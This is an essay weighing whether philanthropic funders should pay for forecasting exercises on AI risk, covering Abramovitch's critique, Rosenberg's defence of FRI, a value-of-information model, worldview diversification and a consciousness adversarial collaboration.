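In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argues that effective altruist funders should stop funding forecasting. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

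He estimates that these funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which he thinks is enough that results should be visible. Animal welfare groups can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, malaria charities to about 200,000 lives saved, and AI policy groups to laws that passed or nearly passed. He sees little sign that forecasts have led to demonstrably better decisions. He thinks funders keep paying because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture. It is a fun game in which people get to be right when others are wrong, and it feels like useful work.

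He also answers funders who might defend the grants as hits-based giving, which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. He argues that this could have justified the early grants, but that funders who give this way have to stop backing projects that don't succeed, because otherwise hits-based giving becomes an excuse for funding anything.

Abramovitch's $100 million total is a rough figure. He said the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, had received millions, but it replied that it hadn't and that it earns most of its money from clients. Abramovitch said he had added up entries in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and would correct the post. His total also covers things as different as public forecasting platforms, prediction market investments and a programming language. The known grants for the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration come to less than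 1% of that total, so he could be right about forecasting in general and wrong about these exercises, or the reverse.

His point about hits is sound, but it has little force until there have been many failures. Suppose a funder makes 30 unrelated grants, each with a 5% chance of a big success. All 30 will fail about 21% of the time, so that outcome would be fair evidence that the odds were worse than the funder thought. Two failures would be almost no evidence, since two such grants will both fail 90% of the time. Anyone who defends another exercise as a long shot should therefore say what would count as a success and when it should be visible.

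In the comments, a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, agreed that people had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but thought it was much too early to know whether the work had been useful. He also doubted that funders should pay for more precision, because he knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. He valued the process of forecasting because it makes people ask useful questions and bring their disagreements into the open.

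### What would count as influence

A commenter in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a discussion that followed Abramovitch's post, asked what metric, threshold or examples would show that forecasting had done enough to deserve its funding. One answer is to sort the evidence into four levels, each harder to demonstrate than the one before.

| Claim | What a funder should ask for |
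|---|---|
| Someone cited the forecast | The document, and what the forecast does in it |
| A decision-maker read it | A record of a meeting, or questions the reader asked about it |
| It changed a decision | The decision-maker's account of what they would have done otherwise |
| It changed the decision for the better | Results, or the opinion of a judge with no stake in forecasting |

A forecast can skip the first level, since private advice can change a decision without anyone citing it. More often, people read a forecast and do nothing. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why forecasting remains a niche activity, gives several reasons. Powerful people may not like having a track record. A good average score means little to someone facing a single big decision. Forecasters usually say whether something will happen, but decision-makers want to know what to do about it.

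Evidence for the third level is best when the decision-maker wrote down a plan before seeing the forecast, because people are bad at remembering what they would have done without it. Grantmakers could do this easily. Those at Coefficient Giving already make probabilistic predictions about how their grants will turn out, so they could also write down what they intend to fund before they read new risk estimates.

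### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, disclosed his conflict of interest when he replied to Abramovitch. He says FRI has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential. He also lists public signs of influence, such as presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *New York Times* and *The Economist*.

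The public evidence reaches the second level of the ladder. Rosenberg's claims about companies and security officials would reach the third, but outsiders can't check them. Confidentiality is a believable reason for not publishing the evidence, since neither AI companies nor security agencies like to explain their decisions, but it would also be a convenient one if the evidence were weak. Abramovitch offered to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see it. Rosenberg says FRI has privately shared its case studies with funders and asked them to judge the impact, so they can assess it better than other readers can. A new funder should ask for the same access and, where possible, talk to the officials and companies directly.

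Little of this influence seems to come from exercises between skeptics and concerned experts. FRI's work on company policies has mostly dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The national security officials were interested in ForecastBench, FRI's test of how well AI systems forecast. If Rosenberg's claims are all true, they are a good reason to fund those projects again, but a much weaker reason to fund another debate about extinction.

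Rosenberg thinks the fairest comparison is with organizations that measure things for everyone's use, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, or with policy think tanks. Their benefits are spread over many people and hard to trace. That is a reason not to demand the kind of proof a malaria charity can give, but it doesn't show that the work is worth its price. Rosenberg also says that most attempts to evaluate such organizations have disappointed him. Abramovitch replied that measuring the benefits is hard but not impossible, and suggested that FRI estimate how much money was at stake in each decision it influenced and how much more likely it had made the change.

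Rosenberg himself writes that forecasting has had far less impact than he had long dreamed of, and that he is unsure whether it will have enough in future. The accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress has underwhelmed him. He has also been surprised by how few experts in industry and policy expect AI to transform the world soon. Their scarcity has made it hard to test that view against the expectation of more gradual change, so FRI now plans to seek out more people who expect rapid transformation. The need for this test is a better argument for including both camps than most of his examples of influence, because it concerns what the forecasts could show later.

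### The call for better benchmarks

One of Rosenberg's examples does come from the tournament, and the public can trace it. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* reports that in November 2023 Open Philanthropy opened a call for new benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. By the time the call closed in July 2024, Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million through it.

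Rosenberg says the tournament partly inspired this call. Tournament participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreement about the dangers didn't depend on those scores, so the benchmarks could do little to settle it. FRI heard that this reasoning played a role in the decision.

The call's text supports a modest version of his claim. Open Philanthropy argued that almost all existing benchmarks failed to measure how well agents could do difficult, open-ended work, so people with different intuitions drew opposite conclusions from the same results. In one footnote, it cited the tournament as an example of a debate that produced little agreement, even though participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise. In another, it cited the 2023 collaboration, which FRI had not yet published, as preliminary evidence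 that harder and more realistic tests could change minds. It also thanked Karger and 12 other outsiders for comments on a draft.

Those footnotes are a small part of the call's argument, which relies more on other researchers' criticisms of benchmarks and on the appearance of agents built from models like GPT-4. METR had already built tests of the kind the call requested, and Anthropic had described some in its safety policy. Open Philanthropy could easily have issued much the same call without the tournament. It was also FRI's main funder and already cared about this dispute, so it was probably the easiest decision-maker for FRI to influence.

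Abramovitch's suggested calculation gives a rough value for the influence. If the tournament made the call 10% more likely, and the benchmarks did 20% more good than whatever the $25 million would otherwise have bought, the tournament's contribution was worth 10% of 20% of $25 million, or $500,000. That is slightly less than the $572,000 the tournament raised. Both percentages are guesses. If the tournament made the call only 2% more likely, its contribution falls to $100,000. The call alone probably doesn't repay the tournament's full cost, but it might repay a decent share.

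All of this assumes that the call for proposals did good. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, which went to senior people in AI safety before the launch, shows that its author expected the project to bring superhuman AI sooner, because good tests show developers what to improve. The author thought the project would do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI was close, if it was, and by making it possible to tie precautions to what AI systems can do. A critic later complained that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents. One of these grants, for about $1 million, went to Princeton University for a test of software engineering.

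Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would make skeptics more worried if AI agents did well and concerned experts less worried if the agents did badly. A funder could check whether this happened by asking both camps if any of the new benchmarks had changed their forecasts. This would cost little and provide the evidence needed for the fourth level of the ladder.

### How a published estimate can do harm

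In response to Rosenberg, a critic of FRI raised the more worrying possibility that its influence is real and harmful. The critic thinks superforecasters are wrong about extinction, so companies that listened to them may have ended up with weaker safety policies, but admitted that this was hard to judge without more details. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed about the biological and cyber risks on which FRI has advised. That is a good answer for work done so far, but it wouldn't apply to a company that used the tournament's estimates to decide how much to worry about losing control of its models.

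The low estimates reassure people more than they should. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to some 30 million expected deaths, yet it sounds negligible. The word "superforecaster" adds to the problem because it suggests proven skill, and nobody has proven skill at forecasting this kind of question.

High estimates can mislead too. Karger has said that experts may be biased toward overestimating the risks, and people who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Abramovitch expects several predictions in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, to turn out wrong, and thinks people in AI safety will then look like the boy who cried wolf.

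The final medians from the 2023 collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, are the easiest numbers to misuse. They largely reflect whom FRI invited, because it recruited each group for its views. They are fine for studying why two such groups disagree, but a journalist who writes that "experts put the risk at 20%" is citing only a group chosen for its concern about AI risk. The tournament's medians are safer to cite because FRI didn't sort the participants by their answers, although they weren't a random sample of experts either.

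People also confuse what the numbers measure when they repeat them. The critic who objected to FRI's influence wrote that superforecasters had put extinction from AI at 1%, but that was their figure for extinction from all causes. Karger, one of the tournament's designers, once made the same mistake when speaking from memory. He gave the tournament's AI estimates as 6% and 1%, when they were 3% and 0.38%. Busy officials are likely to mix them up too.

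How much harm these estimates do depends on what people would cite without them. Rosenberg points out that *AI 2027*, surveys of AI researchers and the predictions of company leaders already shape careers and policy. People would keep citing those numbers if FRI stopped publishing, and a reader who hears only from company leaders gets a forecast from people with billions of dollars at stake. Readers who see two estimates from groups that disagree at least have a reason not to rely on either one. They lose that reason when someone quotes only the estimate they like, so FRI would do well to state both numbers, the date and how it chose the participants in the same sentence.

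## Comparing the exercise with splitting the budget between worldviews

A funder who can't choose between the two camps' estimates can give some money to each camp's priorities. Open Philanthropy adopted this approach for its whole portfolio about ten years ago, under the name worldview diversification. If this approach works well enough, a funder has little need to learn which camp is right, and so little reason to pay for another exercise.

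### The case for splitting the money

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of very debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving. The beliefs can be about facts, morality, or how to reason when evidence is thin. One worldview favors proven health charities, another favors farm animals, and another favors work against global catastrophes, including those AI might cause.

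Karnofsky starts with the argument against splitting the budget. An investor who bets everything and loses goes bankrupt, but a philanthropist who does the same only fails to do good, and can therefore seek the highest expected return. If backing one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as backing the others, even a 1% chance that it is right would justify backing it alone.

His main reply is that returns diminish. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed in 2016 that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He imagines ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. An even split gets five units of good from the best worldview and nine from the rest, for a total of 14. Putting all the money behind the best one only doubles its five units to ten. If returns diminish at that rate, concentrating the money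 does more good only if the best of the ten worldviews is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

Karnofsky considered the main worldviews close in plausibility because he could imagine more careful thought leading him to favor any of them. This was partly because he saw intelligent people reject each worldview despite knowing the arguments for it. The 2023 collaboration found the same pattern in the dispute over AI risk, so its failure to produce agreement gives a funder some reason to hedge by splitting the budget.

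Karnofsky also argues from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich person should fund everyone's best projects until returns diminished. By his figures, the rich person would then achieve half as much by their own standards, while the others would achieve far more than they could have alone.

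A funder that splits its budget also has staff and contacts in several fields, so it can expand quickly in one of them if its opinion changes. But Karnofsky thought splitting made no sense for a person giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### How the funder has revised the idea

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The size of a bucket would depend on how plausible its worldview seemed, how much good was at stake if it was right, and what bargains the worldviews might strike if they were separate people. In one such bargain, work on the long-term future would get more money if the chance of civilization permanently collapsing within 100 years rose above some level, and work on present needs would get more if the chance fell below another.

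Under a bargain like that, a funder needs an estimate of the risk to hedge. Open Philanthropy was also open to paying for research on which worldviews are right, though it expected to find few such projects to fund.

Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more weight on morality. It lists four worldviews, which focus on global health, global catastrophes, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving now holds that the most compelling reason to split the budget is that these worldviews value different things and may share no scale for comparing them. More information can't settle such a disagreement, for example over how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's.

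In the 2023 dispute, both camps wanted to avoid human extinction and disagreed mostly about how likely it was. Evidence can bear on that, even if it arrives slowly, so the funder's leading reason for hedging doesn't apply to AI risk. But Karnofsky's older reasons still apply. Spending on AI safety has diminishing returns, as it does elsewhere, and no single event will settle the camps' disagreement about how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

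### What critics say

Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a fixed split wastes money. Suppose a foundation gives $50 million a year to AI safety and the same to global health. This year, the last $1 million for AI safety buys two units of safety, while another $1 million for health would buy five units of health. Next year, the figures swap because good AI safety projects are plentiful and good health projects are scarce. If the foundation moved $1 million to health this year and $1 million to AI safety next year, it would end up with three more units of each than under the fixed split.

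Trades between the worldviews could fix this, but Sempere dislikes that remedy because the rate of exchange would depend on which side bargained better. He would rather have funders estimate how much they value progress in each area and then even out the returns. He guesses that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could get better estimates for less than $10 million. He works for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which does this sort of estimation, so he has some stake in the advice.

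His objection is sound against a rigid split. Open Philanthropy's practical answer was that stable budgets let specialists plan and spare them from comparing every grant with every grant in other fields. A funder can accept this reasoning and still move money between areas when the difference in returns is large.

*EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, an essay by a supporter of splitting the budget, criticizes how the funder defines its worldviews. The author would divide them mainly by how far a funder should trust explicit estimates of expected value, which the author considers a largely empirical question. Funders who trust these estimates a lot will back long shots such as preventing extinction, while others will prefer reliable gains in health and human capacity. This division is similar to the one between the 2023 camps, so evidence about how theoretical arguments on AI have fared would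 help a funder decide how much to stake on long shots.

### What an answer is worth to a funder who splits

A simple model can put a rough price on finding out who is right. It is only an illustration, and its inputs don't come from any real funder. Suppose either AI catastrophe is a real prospect and only grants against it do much good, or it is a distraction and only other grants do. The funder gives the AI worldview a probability w and spends a share x of its budget B on it. The good done is the logarithm of the money spent on the worldview that turns out to be right, so every doubling of that money adds the same amount. The funder can expect to do this much good:

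w ln(xB) + (1 − w) ln((1 − x)B)

The total is highest when x equals w, so a funder who gives the AI worldview a 30% chance should spend 30% of the budget on it. The total is then ln B − H, where H is the funder's uncertainty. FRI used the same measure of uncertainty for its cruxes, but here it is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A funder who gives the AI worldview a 50% chance has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats and does as much good as someone who knew the truth but had half the money.

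An answer that removes I nats of uncertainty does as much good as multiplying the budget by e^I. For a funder who gives each worldview a 50% chance of being right, removing 5% of the uncertainty means removing 0.035 nats. That is worth about 3.5% of the budget, or $3.5 million if the budget is $100 million. Such an answer might move the funder to 63% or 37%, with equal chances of each. Removing 1% of the uncertainty, which might mean a move to 56% or 44%, is worth about $0.7 million. A funder who is already 90% sure of one worldview has less to gain, because removing 5% of the remaining uncertainty is worth about $1.6 million.

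These values depend on diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder would put everything behind the likelier worldview, and an answer would be worth nothing unless it changed which worldview was likelier. A funder at 80% who expected to move to 71% or 89% would spend the money the same way in both cases. At 50%, almost any answer would change the choice, and a move to 63% or 37% would be worth 26% of the budget. Karnofsky's guess about returns falls between the logarithmic and linear cases. If it held at every scale, the same answer would be worth about 5% of the budget to a funder at 50%.

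Putting FRI's percentages straight into this model would be a mistake. The METR question, for example, would remove about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen, but a funder needs to know which worldview is the better guide to giving. If the risk is 20%, the concerned group is right to want a lot of money spent on it, even though a catastrophe probably won't happen.

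Funders could make better use of the results by treating the camps as rival hypotheses and estimating how much they would learn from the METR answer about which to believe. The concerned camp's median forecast for a finding by 2030 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. A funder who started at 50% for each camp would move to 96% for the concerned camp after a finding, and to 43% if there were none by 2030. On average, learning the answer would remove about 11% of the funder's uncertainty about which camp is right.

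That calculation assumes that whichever camp is right about 2030 is certain to be the better guide to giving. The tournament's scores don't support this assumption, because short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk. If that camp has only a 60% chance of being the better guide, the funder would move to just 59% or 49%.

| What the funder learns, starting from 50% | Uncertainty removed | Worth on $100 million |
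|---|---|---|
| An answer that moves it to 63% or 37% | 5% | $3.5 million |
| An answer that moves it to 56% or 44% | 1% | $0.7 million |
| The METR answer, if being right about 2030 settles who is the better guide | 11% | $8.0 million |
| The METR answer, if it gives a 60% chance of being the better guide | 0.4% | $0.26 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 30 only because they use different values for how much a forecast for 2030 reveals about the rest of the century, which nobody has measured.

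### What one exercise costs

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned participant spent 31. With 11 people in each group, that makes a rough total of 1,220 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the participants' time would have cost $122,000. The figure would be $61,000 at $50 an hour and $244,000 at $200.

The staff, who moderated the discussions and wrote the questions, probably cost more than the participants. The write-up has seven authors, and six other people helped with moderating, data analysis or editing. If their work added up to two years of one person's time at $150,000 a year, the staff cost $300,000 and the whole exercise about $420,000. Paying the participants $100 an hour would have left only $28,000 of the project's $150,000 grant, so other funding presumably covered much of the staff time.

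A similar exercise would also use the time of AI safety researchers, who are scarce. But the concerned group spent 341 hours, about two months of one person's full-time work, which is a small loss to the field.

### What is left after the discounts

The $3.5 million is the value of an answer, so it doesn't by itself justify spending $420,000 on an exercise, which mostly produces questions. Evaluators and news reports will answer many of those questions whether or not anyone pays for another exercise.

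For example, Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He points to new models, AI systems that do large amounts of engineering work, and measurements by METR and Epoch AI. He also links to FRI's scores from the 2022 tournament. The scores may have helped persuade him, but most of his evidence was AI progress itself.

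If a new exercise accounts for a fifth of what the funder learns, its value falls from $3.5 million to $0.7 million.

The funder would also have to wait until 2030 for most of the answers. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a four-year wait reduces the value of $700,000 to about $480,000. That rate is high for a charity, but AI funders have reason to spend early. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. A funder that spends early will also have less left to redirect in 2030.

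Even then, the funder might not act. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to change budgets gradually, sometimes over several years, and to stay in fields where it had already built up staff and knowledge. Those habits are sensible, but they make it easy to ignore an answer that justifies moving a tenth of the budget. If there is a 30% chance that the funder changes the split as it should, the exercise is worth about $140,000 to this funder, a third of its cost.

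On these assumptions, an exercise breaks even for a funder that will still have about $300 million to allocate when the answers arrive. A funder with $10 million left would gain about $14,000, so it should let others pay. A funder with $1 billion left would gain about $1.4 million, more than three times the cost. The discounts are guesses. If the exercise's share of the credit and the chance of action were both half as large, the break-even budget would rise to $1.2 billion.

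Coefficient Giving is one of the few philanthropic funders that operate at that scale. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Smaller funders could share the cost, since everyone can use the results once FRI publishes them.

The model may still overstate the exercise's value, because it treats money as a funder's main constraint. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is now the main limit on its AI work. An answer worth an extra $3.5 million is less useful to a funder that already struggles to spend its budget well.

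### Whether the size of the risk changes what a funder does

All of this assumes that a funder with a different estimate of the risk would spend money differently. If the policy response should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, as one skeptic thought, a funder could work on reducing the risk without first settling the disagreement over its probability.

With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that 60% of them die means 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. Either number justifies a serious effort, which seems to support the skeptic.

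But the difference can matter when a funder decides how much to spend. If $1 billion of grants would cut the risk by a thousandth of its size, they would save 1.2 million expected lives at about $830 each if the risk is 25%, but only 48,000 at about $21,000 each if it is 1%. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets the current bar for its health grants at $100 per year of healthy life, or about $5,000 to save a person with 50 years left. The AI grants would easily meet that bar at a risk of 25% but fall far short of it at 1%.

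The result depends just as much on how well the grants work. If $1 billion cut the risk by a hundredth of its size, the AI grants would win at both estimates. If it cut the risk by a hundred-thousandth, they would lose at both. The gap between 1% and 25% changes this choice only if $1 billion cuts the risk by somewhere between about one part in 6,000 and one part in 240. A funder should therefore want an estimate of what its money can achieve at least as much as a better estimate of the danger. (The example counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would favor the AI grants at a much lower risk.)

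Beliefs about AI also affect how fast a funder spends, even on other causes. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more money for such programs in future. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that aid would matter less later. Expecting such AI sooner is therefore a reason to spend health money sooner. This reason depends on when AI transforms the world rather than on how likely it is to kill everyone, and the 2023 camps were far apart on timing too.

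The risk estimate matters most for policies with large downsides. Requiring tests of new AI models is fairly cheap, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could support it as readily as someone who puts it at 25%. A ten-year halt to the development of advanced AI would delay new medicines and economic growth along with the danger, a trade-off that someone at 25% might accept but someone at 1% might well refuse.

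Hedging also works badly for such policies. A funder can pay for both malaria nets and AI safety research without either grant undermining the other. But if it pays one group to campaign for a halt and another to campaign against one, much of their work cancels out. The model leaves this out, so when the rival worldviews call for opposite actions, it understates the value of finding out which is right.

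### When to find out and when to split

Paying for the exercise makes most sense for a funder with a very large budget that is close to changing its mind about an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to back a halt. The results also have to arrive while the funder still has money to reallocate. If the concerned camp is right about timing, 2030 may be too late for many of the most important grants, so a funder who takes that possibility seriously has to spend a good deal before the results come in.

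A small donor can usually skip both the exercise and the split. Large funders already support both AI safety and global health, so a person with $100,000 can give it all to whichever cause seems better without leaving the other unfunded. A funder whose doubts are about values also has little to gain from forecasts, because no finding by METR will show how much weight future generations deserve.

Most large funders would do well to split the money now and write down in advance what would change the split. Under the model's rule, for example, a funder at 50% who thinks that being right about 2030 gives a camp a 60% chance of being the better guide would raise AI's share to 59% after a METR finding and lower it only to 49% if none came by 2030. Open Philanthropy's bargain over the risk of collapse was a similar rule, but it didn't specify the thresholds.

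A written rule takes little effort to write, and it addresses one of the biggest discounts in the calculation, the chance that the funder never acts. If the rule raised the chance that the funder acts from 30% to 60%, the exercise would be worth twice as much, and a funder would break even with about $150 million left to allocate.

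## Comparing the exercise with direct research

The 2023 results are a reason not to repeat the project. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics mostly didn't find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive, but would change their views if real-world demonstrations confirmed those arguments. Another eight weeks of conversation would mainly give the skeptics more arguments. A funder who wants skeptics to see demonstrations can pay researchers to test AI systems and publish the results.

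That reasoning is sound, but the demonstrations might not change the skeptics' views much. The skeptics may have misjudged how they would react, and they predicted only small changes in their estimates. Even an alarming answer to the METR question would leave the median skeptic's estimate of the risk at 1% or less.

### Three different purchases

A funder can pay to find out what evidence would change people's minds, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023. It can pay researchers to gather that evidence, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself out of a sealed-off network. Or it can pay for work that lowers the risk whichever camp is right, such as protecting models from theft.

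| Purchase | What the grant produces | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what would change minds | A ranked list of questions, with forecasts for each answer | Someone answers the questions, and someone with money or power acts on the answers |
| Producing the evidence | Test results | Someone with money or power acts on them |
| Reducing the risk | Safer systems, better rules or more people to work on them | Companies or governments adopt them |

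Some grants serve more than one of these purposes. If researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment, they would reduce the risk and also give the concerned group the evidence it most wants. An evaluation reduces the risk directly if the results lead a company to hold back a dangerous model.

Asking what would change minds is also getting cheaper. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to map the debate from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It collects the main arguments of AI optimists and pessimists about extinction, jobs and human relationships, and identifies the question each dispute depends on. It concludes, much as FRI did, that the sides differ mainly in what they expect to happen and why, not in their moral values. According to the paper, an onlooker can use this method to learn much of what adversarial collaboration took months to find.

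This is a fair challenge to exercises that mainly describe the disagreement. It applies less to FRI's conditional forecasts, because podcast guests rarely say how much a particular test result would change their views. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and notes that an AI won't get bored of making the huge number of conditional forecasts that a search for cruxes needs. But those forecasts would show what would change the AI's estimate, not a skeptic's. Someone would still have to ask the skeptic, though perhaps for only a few hours, about questions that software had already narrowed down.

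### What each purchase costs

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, records 2025 grants to FRI that come to about $3.4 million a year (*Forecasting Research Institute*, 2025). Exercises between skeptics and concerned experts account for at most a small part of that.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants for AI policy research and for tools that measure what AI can do. The largest grant in the table below went to MATS, a program that trains and mentors new researchers in AI alignment and governance. The figure for that grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, which copies the funder's description. The wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, so a funder should confirm the figure.

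| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Training safety researchers | $23.6 million over two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting research | $10.1 million over three years |
| University of Oxford | AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $3.0 million |
| Epoch AI | Improving the FrontierMath benchmark | $70,000 |
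| SecureBio | A dashboard of AI's biological capabilities | $18,548 |

MATS receives about $11.8 million a year under its grant, three and a half times as much as FRI. Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 was about 47 times FRI's yearly amount. The average grant in that program was less than $785,000, and a new exercise would cost around $420,000, a little more than half as much. That $420,000 would also pay for six grants the size of Epoch AI's, although grants that small probably rely on staff whom other grants already support.

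A funder can't compare cost-effectiveness from these prices alone, because nobody has measured how much a year of MATS or a year of FRI lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Speed is easier to compare. The 2023 collaboration lasted eight weeks, but the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), came out two and a half years later, and most of the questions won't resolve until 2030. Evaluators can often report on a new model within months.

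A funder can also ask who else would pay for each kind of work. AI companies have their own reasons to test their models, and the UK AI Security Institute tests them too. According to one commenter on Abramovitch's post, AI companies also pay FRI for forecasts that help them plan safety measures. But a company has little reason to pay skeptics and worried researchers to list what would change their minds about extinction. Probably only philanthropists would fund that, which counts in the exercise's favor only if it is worth doing.

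### Should forecasting meet the same bar?

Since the Forecasting Fund closed, forecasting has had to draw on the same budgets as AI safety research. One commenter replied to Rosenberg's defense of forecasting that little of the defense would remain without the arguments about AI. If so, the commenter wrote, forecasting of FRI's kind may be a branch of AI safety. It would then have to compete with everything else AI safety money could buy, which is a much higher bar.

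Rosenberg agreed that AI grants were broadly the right comparison, but argued that funders should treat "AI measurement" as a separate field, alongside governance, technical research and training, because it can help people in those fields act more effectively. Philanthropists and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on understanding the problem better.

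The commenter is right about the bar in principle, because money spent on an exercise could have gone to a safety researcher. In practice, nobody can express the bar as a number, because the benefits of most safety research are as hard to measure as those of forecasting. A funder can still ask both kinds of applicant who will use the work, what those users will do differently, and what would happen without the grant. It can also compare the exercise with the best safety proposal it would otherwise turn down. If the funder is limited more by staff than by money, as Coefficient Giving says it is, one grant to an organization it already knows has an advantage over several grants to unfamiliar ones.

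Rosenberg's reply is weaker than it sounds, because any cheap project, useful or not, takes a small fraction of a large field's funding. The fraction may not be so small, either. The commenter who mentioned FRI's work for companies guessed that forecasting gets about $10 million a year of AI and long-term funding, and reached that figure only by including groups such as METR. Abramovitch thought the total was closer to $25 million. Those guesses are about 3% and 7% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025.

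A forecasting exercise is useful to funders only if they change their grants because of it. Suppose an exercise costs $420,000 and leads funders to move some grants to projects that do 20% more good per dollar. They would have to move $2.1 million to make up for its cost. To make up for FRI's full $3.4 million a year, they would have to move about $17 million every year, or 5% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to AI.

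Funders sometimes move money in response to research. The commenter with the $10 million estimate said that studies of how hard it would be to make affordable cultured meat had plausibly redirected millions of dollars in animal welfare to better uses, such as campaigns against cages. Another commenter wasn't sure the studies had changed people's views in the right direction. In AI, the tournament may have similarly influenced Open Philanthropy's $25 million call for benchmarks. Redirecting money should also be easier now than in most years, because Coefficient Giving's AI budget is growing so fast that the funder can support better projects without taking money from old ones.

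However, an exercise about extinction gives even a responsive funder little guidance on what to fund within AI safety. The 2023 questions were about what would change people's estimates of the danger, which matters when a funder chooses between AI and malaria. The answers don't show whether a million dollars would do more good in computer security or in alignment research. Rosenberg's argument works better for forecasts of how much a particular safeguard would reduce a particular risk, the kind he says decision-makers often find most helpful.

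### Whether experiments settle disputes

The case for paying for evidence depends on whether evidence can settle a dispute between people committed to opposing views. A recent collaboration on theories of consciousness tested this about as well as possible. A review of earlier experiments in that field found that only 7% had tested more than one theory at once, and only 15% had ended up challenging a theory.

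The collaboration compared two of the best-known theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's proponents expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain.

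With support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, proponents of both theories worked with neutral researchers to design experiments for which the theories predicted different results. They set out these predictions two years before the results appeared in *Nature*, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). They also agreed on what would count as passing or failing, and on how much each prediction mattered.

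*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment in which 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and measured the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. At least two laboratories used each method, and only neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

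Both theories failed important tests. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst was strong, but the second was generally missing. Prefrontal activity also showed whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or which object.

Integrated information theorists had predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchronization. The theory passed another test, because some activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture did. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

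Neither side gave up its theory. In a supplement to the paper, the integrated information theorists wrote that the results supported their overall claim. They suggested that the failed prediction might be due to too few electrodes, since the patients had only 12 in the visual areas that mattered most for it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also thought they might have predicted the wrong frequency.

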